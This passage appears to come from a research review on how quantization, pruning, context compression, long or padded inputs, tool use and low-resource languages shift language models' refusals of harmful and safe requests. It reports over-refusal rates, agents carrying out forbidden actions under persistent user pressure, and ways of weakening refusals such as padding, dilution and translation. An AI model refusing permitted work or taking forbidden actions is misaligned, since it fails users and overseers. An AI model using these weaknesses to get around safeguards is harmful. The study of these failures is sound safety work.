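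Qwen3-4B, by contrast, seems to have become more permissive. Its refusals of harmless jailbreak-style requests fell from 21.0 to 12.4 per cent, and its harmful compliance on the 200 jailbreaks that Kaya used for development rose from 23.5 to 33.5 per cent. Together, these changes left d' nearly constant in the table. But on the 400 held-out jailbreaks, harmful compliance rose by only 3.8 points, which was not significant after correction, so the size of the shift is doubtful. The 4-bit SmolLM2-360M in Abbas and colleagues' study is a firmer example, since it refused significantly fewer of both the harmless and the harmful prompts.

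In Kaya's study, a build of Qwen2.5-3B in MXFP4, another 4-bit format, came closest to showing both failures. It refused 32.0 per cent of XSTest's safe prompts, up from 26.0, and its compliance with SORRY-Bench's harmful requests rose by 3.2 percentage points. The increase in refusals was not significant after correction, and the build hardly differed from the original on the development jailbreaks. In 10.5 per cent of its replies to harmless prompts, it also failed to stop and went on to write an invented message from the user.

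### Mirrored, shuffled and scaled errors

Kaya then tested whether the direction of each shift came from the model or from the rounding errors. Let W be the original weights and E the rounding errors, so that the 4-bit weights are W + E. If rounding turns a weight of 0.34 into 0.30, its error is −0.04. Kaya made several altered copies of Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B:

- a mirrored copy, W − E, in which this weight would be 0.38
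- copies with half and double the error, in which it would be 0.32 and 0.26
- three shuffled copies, which kept the real errors but swapped them among neighbouring weights
- three random copies, with errors of the same overall size drawn from a bell curve

If any disturbance of this size made Llama more cautious, the mirrored, shuffled and random copies should all be more cautious. The table shows the change in harmful compliance from the original model, in percentage points.

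| Change to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit build | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Mirrored error | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Half the error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Double the error | +10.7 | −17.8 |
| Three shuffled copies | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Three random copies | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |

Reversing the errors reversed the estimated shift in both models, and larger errors produced larger shifts. Neither shift from the reversed errors is significant by itself, but each differs clearly from the real build's shift. The shifts in the shuffled and random copies average close to zero, at +0.4 points for Qwen and −1.1 for Llama. Kaya concludes that the direction of each shift depends on the specific rounding errors, not on a general tendency of the model.

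In the margin formula, m' = a·m + b + e, this means a build can have its own offset b in addition to the scatter e. The offset may average out over many possible sets of errors, but an operator deploys only one set.

The experiment provides weaker evidence that real rounding errors are special. One random copy of Llama complied 6.5 points more often than the original and one shuffled copy 7.3 points less often, both significant before any correction, so arbitrary errors can also change refusal rates substantially. The standard deviation of Llama's six results is about 5 points, which puts the real build a little under two standard deviations from their average. Any errors of this size may be able to produce a shift that large. Kaya's interval for the difference between the real and random copies doesn't rule this out, because it accounts for variation between prompts but not between sets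 of errors. The evidence is stronger for Qwen2.5-3B, where the real build is nearly three standard deviations from the average.

Part of Llama's shift may also come from something all its rounding errors have in common. The shuffled copies averaged −4.8 points, about half the real shift. The real and mirrored results average −3.3 points, about a third of the real shift, but they would cancel out if the effect depended only on the sign of the errors.

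Screening builds by perplexity can miss changes in how a model responds to jailbreaks. Llama's copy with half the error had a perplexity only about half a per cent higher than the original's when measured on the original's harmless replies, but the share of jailbreaks it fulfilled was already 5.8 points lower.

### Builds with the same number of bits

Other quantization methods produce different rounding errors, and Kaya's results for them vary just as much. AWQ and GPTQ use sample text to choose the rounded values. Q4_K_M is a format from the program llama.cpp, and Kaya compared it with an unquantized copy running in the same program.

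| Build | Bits per weight | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default 4-bit | 4.50 | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| AWQ | 4.50 | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| GPTQ | 4.50 | build failed | −5.2 |
| MXFP4 | 4.25 | −0.7 | −16.0 |
| Q4_K_M | 5.00 | −1.2 | +2.5 |

The results for Q4_K_M are not significant in either model. Its extra half bit per weight doesn't explain this for Qwen2.5-3B, because a build that used the default method with smaller groups also had 5.00 bits per weight and raised harmful compliance by 4.1 points. General damage doesn't predict the shifts either. MXFP4 raised Qwen2.5-3B's perplexity by about 30 per cent, twice the default build's increase, but left its forced-start behaviour unchanged.

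### Movement along the refusal direction

Kaya also looked for the shifts in the models' activations, measuring each model's projection onto the refusal direction just before it starts to generate. This projection measures how far the model's state points towards refusal. If movement along this direction caused the shifts, builds that comply more than the original should have lower projections, and builds that comply less should have higher ones.

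The default 4-bit builds fit this prediction. The projection fell by 0.80 in Qwen2.5-3B and rose by 0.13 in Llama-3.2-3B, and the mirrored copies moved the opposite way. But several other builds of Qwen2.5-3B had a similar drop without complying more, including MXFP4 (−0.61) and one of the random copies (−0.66). In the free start, the default build's projection fell further, by 1.42, but its compliance did not significantly change. Llama's copy with double the error was also an exception, because its projection fell although it was the most cautious of all.

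Across all builds, the rank correlation between projection and compliance was −0.44 for Qwen2.5-3B (p = 0.10) and −0.54 for Llama-3.2-3B (p = 0.047). Both correlations have the expected sign but are too weak for the projection to replace a test of the replies.

### Removing whole layers

Depth pruning does far more damage than 4-bit rounding. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (October 2026) tests depth pruning on four models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters. The researchers mainly removed the layers that changed their input least: two of 16 in Llama-3.2-1B and in OLMo-2-1B, four of 24 in SmolLM2-1.7B, and seven of 28 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Afterwards the models could barely do school arithmetic or call software tools.

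On 100 unsafe XSTest prompts, the original models refused between 66 and 97 per cent and the pruned ones between 29 and 51 per cent. The study combines this rate with the results on 100 safe prompts in a balanced score. Because a model that refuses at random scores 0.5, the researchers subtract 0.5 from the score before they compare the pruned model with the original. What remains is half the difference between the two refusal rates, so the corrected measure is:

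retention = (H − FA after pruning) ÷ (H − FA before pruning)

Retention was 0.64 for OLMo, 0.39 for Llama, 0.37 for Qwen and 0.29 for SmolLM2. Without the correction, the figures would be between 0.75 and 0.85, and the damage would look mild.

Qwen shows why a drop in false refusals can be misleading. Before pruning, it refused 97 per cent of the unsafe prompts and 51 per cent of the safe ones, a difference of 46 points. Pruning reduced the difference to about 17 points, 37 per cent of its original size. Since every pruned model refused between 29 and 51 per cent of the unsafe prompts, Qwen must have refused between 12 and 34 per cent of the safe ones. Its d' fell from 1.9 to about 0.5. Someone who tested only safe prompts would conclude that pruning had removed much of the model's excessive caution.

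By the same arithmetic, pruned OLMo refused at most about 7 per cent of safe prompts, so nearly all its errors were false compliance.

Noise alone would have left Qwen's false refusal rate near 50 per cent, so something must also have made refusals rarer on both kinds of prompt. The threshold for refusing may have risen, but garbled text could have had the same effect. The researchers counted a reply as a refusal only if one of 27 phrases appeared near its beginning, so nonsense without such a phrase counted as an answer. If pruning had turned 63 per cent of Qwen's replies to each kind of prompt into such nonsense, the refusal rate would have fallen from 97 to 36 per cent on unsafe prompts and from 51 to 19 per cent on safe ones, which fits the published figures. In its coherent replies, Qwen would then still distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones as well as before. One of the researchers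 checked 240 replies and agreed with the phrase matching on 92 per cent, but checked only whether each reply was a refusal, not whether the other replies were coherent.

### Retraining after pruning

The researchers then retrained the pruned models on replies from the unpruned originals. The training data covered six areas, including safety. For Qwen, the table compares three ways of dividing one million training tokens among these areas. Some of the rates for unsafe prompts are calculated from the balanced scores.

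| Version of Qwen2.5-1.5B | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | Balanced score | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97% | 51% | 0.73 | 1.9 |
| Pruned | 29–51% | 12–34% | 0.58 | 0.4–0.6 |
| Retrained, equal data for each area | about 99% | 59% | 0.70 | about 2 |
| Retrained, more data for the most damaged skills | about 68% | 9% | 0.80 | 1.8 |
| Retrained, no safety data | 50% | 6% | 0.72 | 1.6 |

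All three divisions restored most of Qwen's ability to tell harmful requests from safe ones, but they left it with very different thresholds for refusing. With equal shares, Qwen learned the original's excessive caution, and it still refused 52 per cent of safe prompts after more than four times as much training. With no safety data, it became much more permissive than the original. These two versions nevertheless have almost the same balanced score (0.70 and 0.72).

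The version without safety data recovered from a d' of about 0.5 to 1.6, even though none of its training examples were chosen to teach refusal. Pruning had therefore probably not erased the model's distinction between safe and unsafe requests, and much of the apparent loss may have come from a general inability to write a proper reply.

SmolLM2's refusal threshold also depended on the training mixture. With equal shares, the model refused 75 per cent of unsafe prompts and 21 per cent of safe ones. When a planning algorithm chose the mixture, those rates were 43 and 8 per cent.

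### Audits that leave out false refusals

Some larger audits can't be placed in the table of patterns because they measure only one of the two error rates or don't report them separately.

von Rad, Cao and Geiger, in *UNICOMP*, measured three aspects of safety: refusal of misuse, resistance to jailbreaks, and avoidance of false refusals. Their main safety score divides each result by the original model's and averages the three ratios. Opposite changes can therefore cancel out. If a model's score for refusing misuse falls from 80 to 60 and its score for answering safe requests rises from 60 to 75, the ratios are 0.75 and 1.25. With no change in jailbreak resistance, the compressed model gets a perfect 100, although its threshold has clearly risen. Llama-3.1-8B scored 100.67 after Wanda had pruned half its weights, which could mean that nothing changed or that two changes offset each other.

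Even a comparison of false compliance alone needs the right baseline. *Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that an attack that changes how the software samples words succeeded on 42.4 per cent of prompts with a 4-bit AWQ build of Llama-2-7B-Chat. The same attack succeeded on 29.8 per cent with the original model, so quantization added about 13 points. The paper's table of original models gives 0.3 per cent, but that rate was measured without this attack, and using it as the baseline would overstate the increase as 42 points.

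*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) reports the most alarming losses of refusal. It tests 51 versions of six models, with up to seven billion parameters, to see whether a version that still writes well can be assumed to be safe. In nine versions, refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points, while the quality of ordinary replies, measured by their similarity to reference texts, stayed within two points of the original's or improved. Seven of these nine were among the study's eleven AWQ and GPTQ versions. The largest drop in refusals was in a GPTQ version of Llama-3.2-1B, whose quality score rose by 8.5 points.

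Kadadekar did not measure refusals of harmless requests. The study's "over-refusal" category instead covers builds that refuse more harmful requests while their quality falls. A drop of 68 points could therefore come from a higher threshold, a loss of discrimination, or both.

The size of the drops is also somewhat uncertain. Builds that lost more refusals tended to begin their remaining refusals in more varied ways, which makes refusals harder to detect by their wording. A language-model judge put the largest drops at 57 points for AWQ and 51 for GPTQ, compared with 62 and 68 on the study's main measure. The judge's drops are still very large, so changes in wording can't explain most of the effect. Scoring with a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, also left each of the nine builds in its original category.

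Kadadekar and Kaya both tested Llama-3.2-3B and got very different results. Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ builds refused harmful requests 23 and 21 points less often than the original. Kaya's AWQ build showed no significant change, and the GPTQ build fulfilled jailbreaks 5.2 points less often. The studies used different prompts, judges and conversion software, any of which might explain the disagreement. But Kaya's experiments with altered rounding errors suggest that the conversion alone could cause it, because two programs that apply the same method can leave different errors in the weights. The studies agree better on Q4_K_M. None of Kadadekar's six builds in that format changed its refusal rate by more than 3 points according to the judge, and neither of Kaya's two shifted significantly.

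## Long inputs and compressed inputs

A long input can change which requests a model refuses, even when the model's weights and cache are intact. It can do this in several ways, which probably differ in how they affect refusals of safe requests and compliance with harmful ones.

A long input may put the request thousands of tokens away from the reply. If the model then gives the request less attention, whether or not the request is harmful, alarming words in it will have less effect on the decision to refuse. We would expect more false compliance and fewer false refusals, as if the threshold for refusing had risen.

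The evidence of harm may be buried in the added text or scattered across it, which should also raise false compliance. Unless the added text is itself alarming, false refusals should change little, because a safe request contains no such evidence. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) studies that exception, in which a model refuses a harmless question because the documents supplied with it contain harmful material.

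A long input can also make the model worse at everything. Its decisions become noisier, so it refuses more safe requests and complies with more harmful ones, if both errors were rare before. The model may also decline because it has lost track of the task rather than because the task seems harmful. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) found that refusals rose steeply as inputs grew, on questions with a false premise, which test accuracy rather than safety. Claude Haiku declined none of these questions at 2,000 tokens and 89.6 per cent at 128,000. General incompetence is therefore the most likely cause of both errors occurring together, although a model too impaired to do its task is also unable to carry out a harmful request.

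### Agents with padded tasks

In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) padded tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful jobs, such as fraud, for agents with simulated tools. They also ran benign tasks. The padding was up to 200,000 tokens long and consisted of random tokens, fiction, reference text or other tasks, either before or after the real task. To make sure that failures came from the padding, they used the easiest version of each task, with step-by-step instructions.

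When random tokens were added after the task, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate on harmful tasks rose from about 5 to about 40 per cent. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80 per cent to about 10 per cent according to the paper's abstract, but only to half the original rate according to its results section. GPT-5 refused most harmful tasks at every length tested, and DeepSeek-V3.1's refusal rate changed little until the padding approached the model's maximum input length.

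Neither shift is a joint failure. Both figures are for harmful tasks, and they moved in opposite directions in different models.

Grok's lower refusal rate also doesn't mean that it did more harm. Its scores on both harmful and benign tasks collapsed between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens, and its benign score was zero by 200,000. Many harmful tasks must have ended with neither a refusal nor a completed task. GPT-4.1-nano's benign score halved, from 80 to 40 per cent, and its score on harmful tasks fell to a third. It refused less at 800,000 tokens than at 200,000 but performed even worse, so refusals can't explain the whole decline.

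Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggers some of the new refusals. They reached the models through outside providers, whose own filters may have contributed. They also plot refusals of benign tasks, but in the discussion they say only that some strict models, such as Grok 4 Fast, refuse them. We would need those rates to place the agents on the graph of operating points. Either caution or confusion could make an agent decline more benign tasks, so to tell them apart someone would also have to read the reasons the agents gave.

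### Distance and dilution

When an agent uses tools, each tool output pushes the user's request further back in its context. In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models harmful requests about images, with and without tools for zooming, tagging, reading text and running code. Tools made every model refuse less often, and the average share of harmful requests the models failed to refuse rose from 32.3 to 38.0 per cent.

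Repeating the request and image just before the final answer reduced these failures by 7.6 per cent on average. This suggests that the distance between the request and the answer matters, though repetition also makes the request a larger share of the input. The tools' output seems to matter less, because a fake zoom tool that returned the original image produced almost the same failure rate as a real one (34.2 against 34.0 per cent). Failures were also more common after more tool calls, but this is weaker evidence because the models determined the number of calls, and a model that immediately identifies a request as one to refuse would probably make few or none.

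*Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar fall in refusals when models could search for information. On one set of harmful prompts, Qwen2.5-3B refused 96 per cent without retrieval and 55 per cent with one of the web-search agents. The depth and accuracy of the search made little difference. Harmful documents do not seem to account for the rise in unsafe answers either, since *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) cites earlier work in which 94.7 per cent of the retrieved documents were safe. Neither the tool experiments nor the search experiments report how often models refused safe requests, so the models may simply have become more permissive.

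The clearest evidence separating the effects of length and dilution comes from guard models, which only label text as safe or unsafe. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) placed harmful and harmless passages in neutral Wikipedia text. As the input grew from 256 to 32,768 words, the share of harmful passages that the guards detected fell from 76 to 25 per cent. When copies of the harmful passage filled the same space instead, the share fell only from 85 to 68 per cent, so most of the loss came from dilution.

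In six guards the researchers examined more closely, attention to the harmful passage dropped to between a third and a fifth of its original level. The margin (the score for "unsafe" minus the score for "safe") shrank with it, and in several guards it often changed sign. The researchers measured margins only on harmful passages, so we don't know whether the margins on harmless ones moved the same way.

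According to *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026), neutral filler does much less damage in ordinary retrieval, where most of the loss that grows with length comes from passages that compete with the right answer. This may be because a retrieval question specifies what to look for, whereas a guard has to detect the harmful passage unprompted.

### Harmful aims that a model must infer

In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) tested whether 15 models would refuse to help with a harmful aim that they had to infer from scattered fragments. No fragment stated the aim in full, and the final question was neutral. For comparison, they also put the complete request in the same kind of text.

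The table shows the average share of responses that did not fulfil the harmful aim.

| | No added text | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim stated in full | 100% | 96% | 95% |
| Aim inferred from fragments | 55% | 43% | 42% |

Scattering the evidence caused most of the drop, before the researchers added any text. Adding text then lowered the average share by about another 12 points, with nearly all of that decline occurring by 16,000 tokens. Individual models differed widely. GPT-oss-120b's share fell from 91 to 40 per cent between the shortest and longest inputs, while Qwen3-next-80b's rose from 44 to 60.

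These figures count partial, confused and off-topic replies as safe, not just refusals, because a response counted as unsafe only if it got the highest score for fulfilling the aim. A model that failed to find the fragments would also have been scored as safe, which might explain why some models scored as safer on longer inputs.

As benign controls, Fu and colleagues replaced the harmful aims with harmless ones and checked whether models could work them out. When GPT-oss-20b had to combine fragments, it worked out the harmless aim in 95 to 100 per cent of cases, even at 64,000 tokens, so it had probably not lost the ability to find and combine the fragments. The researchers did not report how often the models refused these harmless versions.

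The false-refusal measurements cover only XSTest's short prompts, for a 7-billion-parameter model and two versions of it with extra safety training. In one version, the training raised the share of safe responses from 34 to 82 per cent when the aim had to be inferred, and raised false refusals from 1.6 to 41.2 per cent. In the other, the figures rose to 55 and 36.4 per cent. At least some of the improvement in safety probably came from a lower threshold for refusing.

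### Both errors as the input grows

Few studies track both kinds of error in one model as its input gets longer. *LongGuard* does so for 13 guards, two of which it tests at both a strict and a loose setting. In 11 of the 15 tests, false alarms became rarer while missed harm increased. The table compares two guards that showed this pattern with two that got worse on both counts.

| Guard, from 256 to 32,768 words | Harmful passages flagged | Harmless passages flagged | Unreadable outputs at 32,768 words |
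|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 66.1% → 14.5% | 7.9% → 1.8% | 0% |
| PolyGuard | 91.9% → 50.3% | 32.8% → 22.2% | 0% |
| WildGuard | 86.4% → 0.1% | 16.3% → 43.1% | 39.7% |
| Nemotron Guard V3 | 78.1% → 16.9% | 13.7% → 45.9% | 36.0% |

The scoring could have produced the joint failure that WildGuard and Nemotron appear to show. Chen and colleagues counted any output without a readable verdict as the wrong answer, so a garbled response to a harmless passage counted as a false alarm. If such outputs occurred about equally often on harmless and harmful passages, they were common enough to account for the whole rise in false alarms in both guards.

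Llama Guard 3 produced no unreadable outputs. It became worse at separating harmful passages from harmless ones (d' fell from 1.8 to 1.1) and much less likely to flag either (c rose from 0.50 to 1.58). As a result, it missed more harmful passages but raised fewer false alarms.

*BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the comparison we need for chat models acting as agents. It tested 13 models in simulated workplaces, over conversations averaging 14.7 turns, and paired adversarial scenarios with "safe twins" in which the rules permitted the action. Mistral Large 3 carried out forbidden actions in 58 per cent of the adversarial scenarios and needlessly refused 32 per cent of the safe twins. GPT-5.6 Sol's figures were 2 and 6 per cent.

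The study breaks down only forbidden actions by conversation length, so it doesn't show whether needless refusals also increased in longer conversations. Mistral's rate of forbidden actions rose from 18 per cent with one turn to 58 per cent over the full conversation, and GPT-4o's rose from 5 to 22 per cent. The longer conversations added pressure as well as text, because the simulated user had more chances to succeed and changed tactics after each refusal. Against a user who did not adapt, GPT-4o's rate over the full conversation was only 11 per cent.

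### Replacing the request with vectors

Operators can compress a long input before the model processes it. In encoder-based context compression, a separate network converts the text into a short series of vectors, which the chat model receives instead of the words. Unlike cache rounding, this method relies on an encoder trained to preserve the text's meaning.

*Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (Nguyen and Lin, 2026) tested two such encoders, ICAE and ARC. Systems normally compress a long document and leave the user's question as text, but Nguyen and Lin compressed the entire request as a stress test. They used 156 safe and 156 harmful prompts, and a language model judged whether each reply was a refusal.

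| Model and encoder | Harmful prompts refused | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.2, ICAE | 62.8% → 10.9% | 0% → 0% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3, ARC | 20.5% → 9.0% | 0% → 0% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, ARC | 96.2% → 36.5% | 0% → 0% |
| LLaMA-2-7B, ICAE | 97.4% → 85.9% | 0% → 3.2% |

Refusals of harmful prompts also fell on HarmBench and AdvBench for all four pairs. Noise alone can't explain the result in the first row, where the refusal rate ended far below 50 per cent.

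### Why a rate at zero hides the cause

A false refusal rate of zero can't fall, so we can't tell from Mistral's zeros whether its threshold rose, or conclude that the model only became more permissive.

Suppose that safe prompts score 0 on average, harmful prompts score 3.33, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the model refuses anything above 3. It refuses 63 per cent of harmful prompts and 0.13 per cent of safe ones. Compression could then cut refusals of harmful prompts to 11 per cent in either of these ways:

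| | Average harmful score | Threshold | True d' | Safe refusals expected in 156 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.33 | 3 | 3.33 | 0.2 |
| Threshold rises | 3.33 | 4.56 | 3.33 | 0.0 |
| Harmful prompts look safer | 1.77 | 3 | 1.77 | 0.2 |

A test with 156 safe prompts would most likely find no refusals in any of the three cases, even though the model has kept its ability to tell safe prompts from harmful ones in one case and lost nearly half of it in another.

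Calculating d' from the observed rates doesn't show which explanation is true. The usual correction for a count of zero gives the same z(FA) before and after, so any drop in z(H) lowers d' by the same amount and raises c by half as much. For Mistral with ICAE, d' would appear to fall from 3.1 to 1.5 and c to rise from 1.2 to 2.0 whichever explanation was true.

Harder safe prompts, such as those in OR-Bench's hard subset, would show whether the threshold rose or the harmful prompts' scores fell. If the original model had refused 20 per cent of them, the same rise in the threshold would have cut that to less than 1 per cent, while a fall in the harmful prompts' scores would have left it at 20 per cent.

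Nguyen and Lin trained a small classifier to estimate whether each compressed vector came from a harmful request, then shifted the vectors towards refusal in proportion to that estimate. At the strongest setting, Mistral with ICAE refused 81 per cent of AdvBench's harmful prompts, compared with 20 per cent with compression alone and 63 per cent without compression. Refusals of safe prompts in the researchers' own set stayed near zero, but rose substantially when they applied the shift without the classifier. Compression had therefore preserved information that separates harmful from safe requests, at least for prompts like those used to train the classifier, but the chat model was no longer using it to refuse.

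LLaMA-2 with ICAE comes closest to both complying with harmful prompts and refusing safe ones. It refused 134 harmful prompts instead of 152, and 5 safe prompts instead of none. With the correction for zero counts, d' falls from 4.6 to 2.9 and c hardly changes, as expected from a loss of discrimination alone. The drop in refusals of harmful prompts is statistically significant, but the rise in refusals of safe prompts narrowly misses significance (p = 0.06).

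## Unfamiliar languages and phrasing

A model may also receive requests unlike those its developers trained it to refuse. This is a distribution shift, a systematic difference between the inputs in use and the inputs in training. It can happen even when the weights, cache and prompt length are unchanged. For instance, users may write in a language that was rare in safety training, spell a language in another script, request an unusual output format or ask the model to speak for a particular kind of person.

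A model that relies on alarming words to detect harm could miss it in unfamiliar wording and still refuse harmless requests that contain alarming words it recognises. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) examined false refusals of harmless requests to make hateful text less toxic. Swear words appeared in more than 30 per cent of the Spanish requests that Qwen2.5-7B falsely refused, but in only about 2 to 8 per cent of those in French, German, Korean and Chinese. The share of false refusals that alarming words explain may therefore vary widely by language.

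### Harder prompts can look like a worse model

Researchers often change the prompts when they test a new language, and harder prompts can raise both error rates even if the model decides as before. Suppose safe prompts score 0 on average and harmful ones 3.3, with a standard deviation of 1, and the model refuses anything above 1.64. Each error rate is about 5 per cent. Suppose the new test's safe prompts are more alarming, averaging 0.8, and its harmful ones are better disguised, averaging 2.5. If the model and threshold stay the same, both error rates rise to about 20 per cent and d' falls from 3.3 to 1.7.

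Refusals of safe prompts are easy to produce. When *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) selected the OR-Bench prompts closest to the point where models start to refuse, false refusals rose in every language and model tested.

*TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes it possible to separate the two changes. The researchers started with JailbreakBench's 100 harmful English prompts and 100 benign ones on similar themes. For example, one harmful prompt asks how to cheat in online exams, and its benign counterpart asks how to get an edge in them. Native speakers corrected machine translations of all 200 into Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Chichewa, Swahili, Yoruba and Xhosa. The researchers also rewrote the harmful prompts for African settings, with local names and institutions, and translated those versions too. The table gives the share of harmful prompts answered, averaged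 over nine models and excluding Xhosa, for which some results are missing.

| Harmful prompts | In English | In six African languages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.8% | 15.3% |
| Rewritten for African settings | 17.0% | 20.5% |

Rewriting the prompts in English accounts for 11 points of the 15-point rise between the original English prompts and the rewritten African-language ones, so most of the rise is not due to the language.

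Akinode and colleagues conclude that cultural grounding makes models more vulnerable, but Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, found the opposite in most of the models they tested. They turned harmful prompts into templates with blanks, translated the templates into as many as 60 languages, and filled the blanks with either generic or local references. Local references lowered harmful compliance on prompts derived from HarmBench in five of seven leading models. TukaBench's rewriting changed more of each prompt than filling in a blank does, so its larger effect may come from the other changes in wording.

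### The same prompts in African languages

TukaBench's translated prompts avoid this confound because every language has the same 200 items. A language model classified each reply as a refusal, an answer, or a deflection, which is an off-target reply that usually suggests the tested model did not understand. The table shows average results for the eight models that Akinode and colleagues tested on both kinds of prompt.

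| | Refused | Answered | Deflected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts, English | 92.0% | 6.4% | 1.6% |
| Harmful prompts, African languages | 74.5% | 16.3% | 9.3% |
| Benign prompts, English | 47.8% | 39.6% | 12.6% |
| Benign prompts, African languages | 39.6% | 32.5% | 27.9% |

False compliance rose in the African languages, but Akinode and colleagues report no clear difference from English in refusals of benign prompts. On average, all eight models refused these prompts slightly less often in the African languages. Both errors rose in only 8 of the 48 combinations of model and African language. Among these, the largest rise in false refusals was from 32 to 42 per cent, for Grok-3 in Hausa, on just 100 prompts.

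Deflection explains the drop in refusals of benign prompts. If we leave out deflected replies, models refused 55 per cent of benign prompts in both English and the African languages, while compliance with harmful prompts rose from 6 per cent in English to 18 per cent. The models were therefore worse at separating harmful requests from benign ones in the African languages. But these benign prompts were a poor test of whether models refuse more safe requests while complying with more harmful ones. Noise pushes refusal rates towards 50 per cent, and models already refused about half of these prompts in English, so noise would hardly have raised the rate.

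Many unhelpful replies to benign prompts reflect poor comprehension. If all unhelpful replies counted as false refusals, that error would rise from 60 to 67 per cent, and the results would look like a joint failure. Poor comprehension also gives little lasting protection against harm. On a set of newly written harmful prompts in Amharic, Grok-4.3 deflected 27 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for the older Grok-3, and answered 18 per cent, compared with 13.

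The automatic judge's labels are also least reliable in the languages where the models perform worst. Native speakers agreed with the judge on 80 per cent of replies in Swahili but only 57 per cent in Amharic. They checked only replies to harmful prompts, so the high rates of false refusal are based only on the judge's labels.

### Both errors in low-resource languages

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) shows the clearest rise in both errors. It mainly studies whether models still represent harm internally when they fail to refuse, but it also reports how often three models refuse harmful and harmless prompts in 23 languages. Each language has translations of the same 572 harmful and 500 harmless test prompts. The table compares English with the average of six low-resource languages: Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer,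 Sinhala and Yoruba.

| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.5% → 28.8% | 0.4% → 13.5% | 3.9 → 0.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 97.9% → 70.3% | 2.0% → 10.1% | 4.1 → 1.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92.7% → 32.5% | 0.4% → 5.9% | 4.1 → 1.1 |

Aziz and colleagues emphasise that refusals of harmless prompts stay low, but models refused more harmless prompts and complied with more harmful ones than in English in 17 of the 18 combinations of model and low-resource language, all except Gemma in Swahili. The rise in false refusals was significant in 15 of these 17 by an ordinary two-sample test. In Amharic, Qwen refused 4.4 per cent of harmful prompts and 5.4 per cent of harmless ones, so its refusals no longer depended on whether a prompt was harmful.

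Alarming words probably didn't cause these false refusals, because the harmless prompts are everyday instructions from a general training set. A model that can't follow Khmer may just say that it can't help. The judge may also have mislabelled other replies as refusals. It matched human labels on 92.5 per cent of 600 replies in the low-resource languages, and most of its mistakes were of this kind. Its published scores imply that it mislabelled roughly 5 to 9 per cent of non-refusals as refusals. In English it found refusals in at most 2 per cent of replies to harmless prompts, so it must have made fewer such mistakes there. This difference in error rates alone could produce much of the apparent rise in false refusals in most of these languages.

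A judge that overcounts refusals could not produce the results for Yoruba, where Qwen refused 39.8 per cent of harmless prompts and Gemma 30.4 per cent. But Yoruba is an outlier, and excluding it lowers the average false refusal rate across the three models from 9.9 to 6.5 per cent. The rise in false compliance is much more reliable, because overcounting refusals would make it look smaller than it is.

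Aziz and colleagues translated the prompts with Google Translate, which adds some uncertainty because a clumsy translation may hide the request. They translated the prompts back into English and found them close in meaning to the originals, but this doesn't show that the translated prompts were worded naturally.

All three models are also small and from 2024. Stronger models' refusal rates may barely change, at least in widely used languages. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) tested prompts that mix English with Spanish or Chinese, and GPT-5.4-mini's refusal rate stayed between 97.4 and 99.5 per cent in all nine arrangements.

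### Training on the missing inputs

If unfamiliar input causes both errors, training on such input should reduce both. Neuwinger and colleagues tried this with harmful and harmless prompts in 44 languages. They trained models first on example replies, then on preferences between pairs of the models' own replies. The results below are for the multilingual prompts derived from HarmBench, which they kept out of training. To calculate d', we can count any reply that did not comply with a harmful prompt as a refusal.

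| Model | Harmful prompts answered | Safe prompts refused | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.3% → 1.4% | 10.3% → 6.3% | 2.5 → 3.7 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 2.3% → 1.3% | 23.2% → 6.0% | 2.7 → 3.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9% → 2.0% | 4.5% → 5.3% | 2.7 → 3.7 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 21.5% → 2.9% | 2.7% → 19.8% | 2.7 → 2.7 |

The two Apertus models refused fewer safe requests and complied with fewer harmful ones. Llama also became much better at separating harmful prompts from safe ones. Olmo became more cautious but no better at telling them apart. Its sensitivity (d') did not change, and its response criterion (c) fell from about 0.6 to −0.5.

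The training helped almost as much in languages it did not include. Refusal learned in many languages may carry over to others, or the models may have learned to handle prompts built from this kind of template in any language. The false refusal rates are probably overstated. Human raters endorsed only 65 per cent of the "benign" labels they checked, against 91 per cent of the harmful ones, so some of the refusals counted as errors may have been reasonable.

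### Refusals caused by an output format

*IndicJR* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested twelve models in twelve South Asian languages. In one version of the test, the model had to reply in JSON, a structured data format, and state whether it was refusing, complying or abstaining. In the other, it could reply freely.

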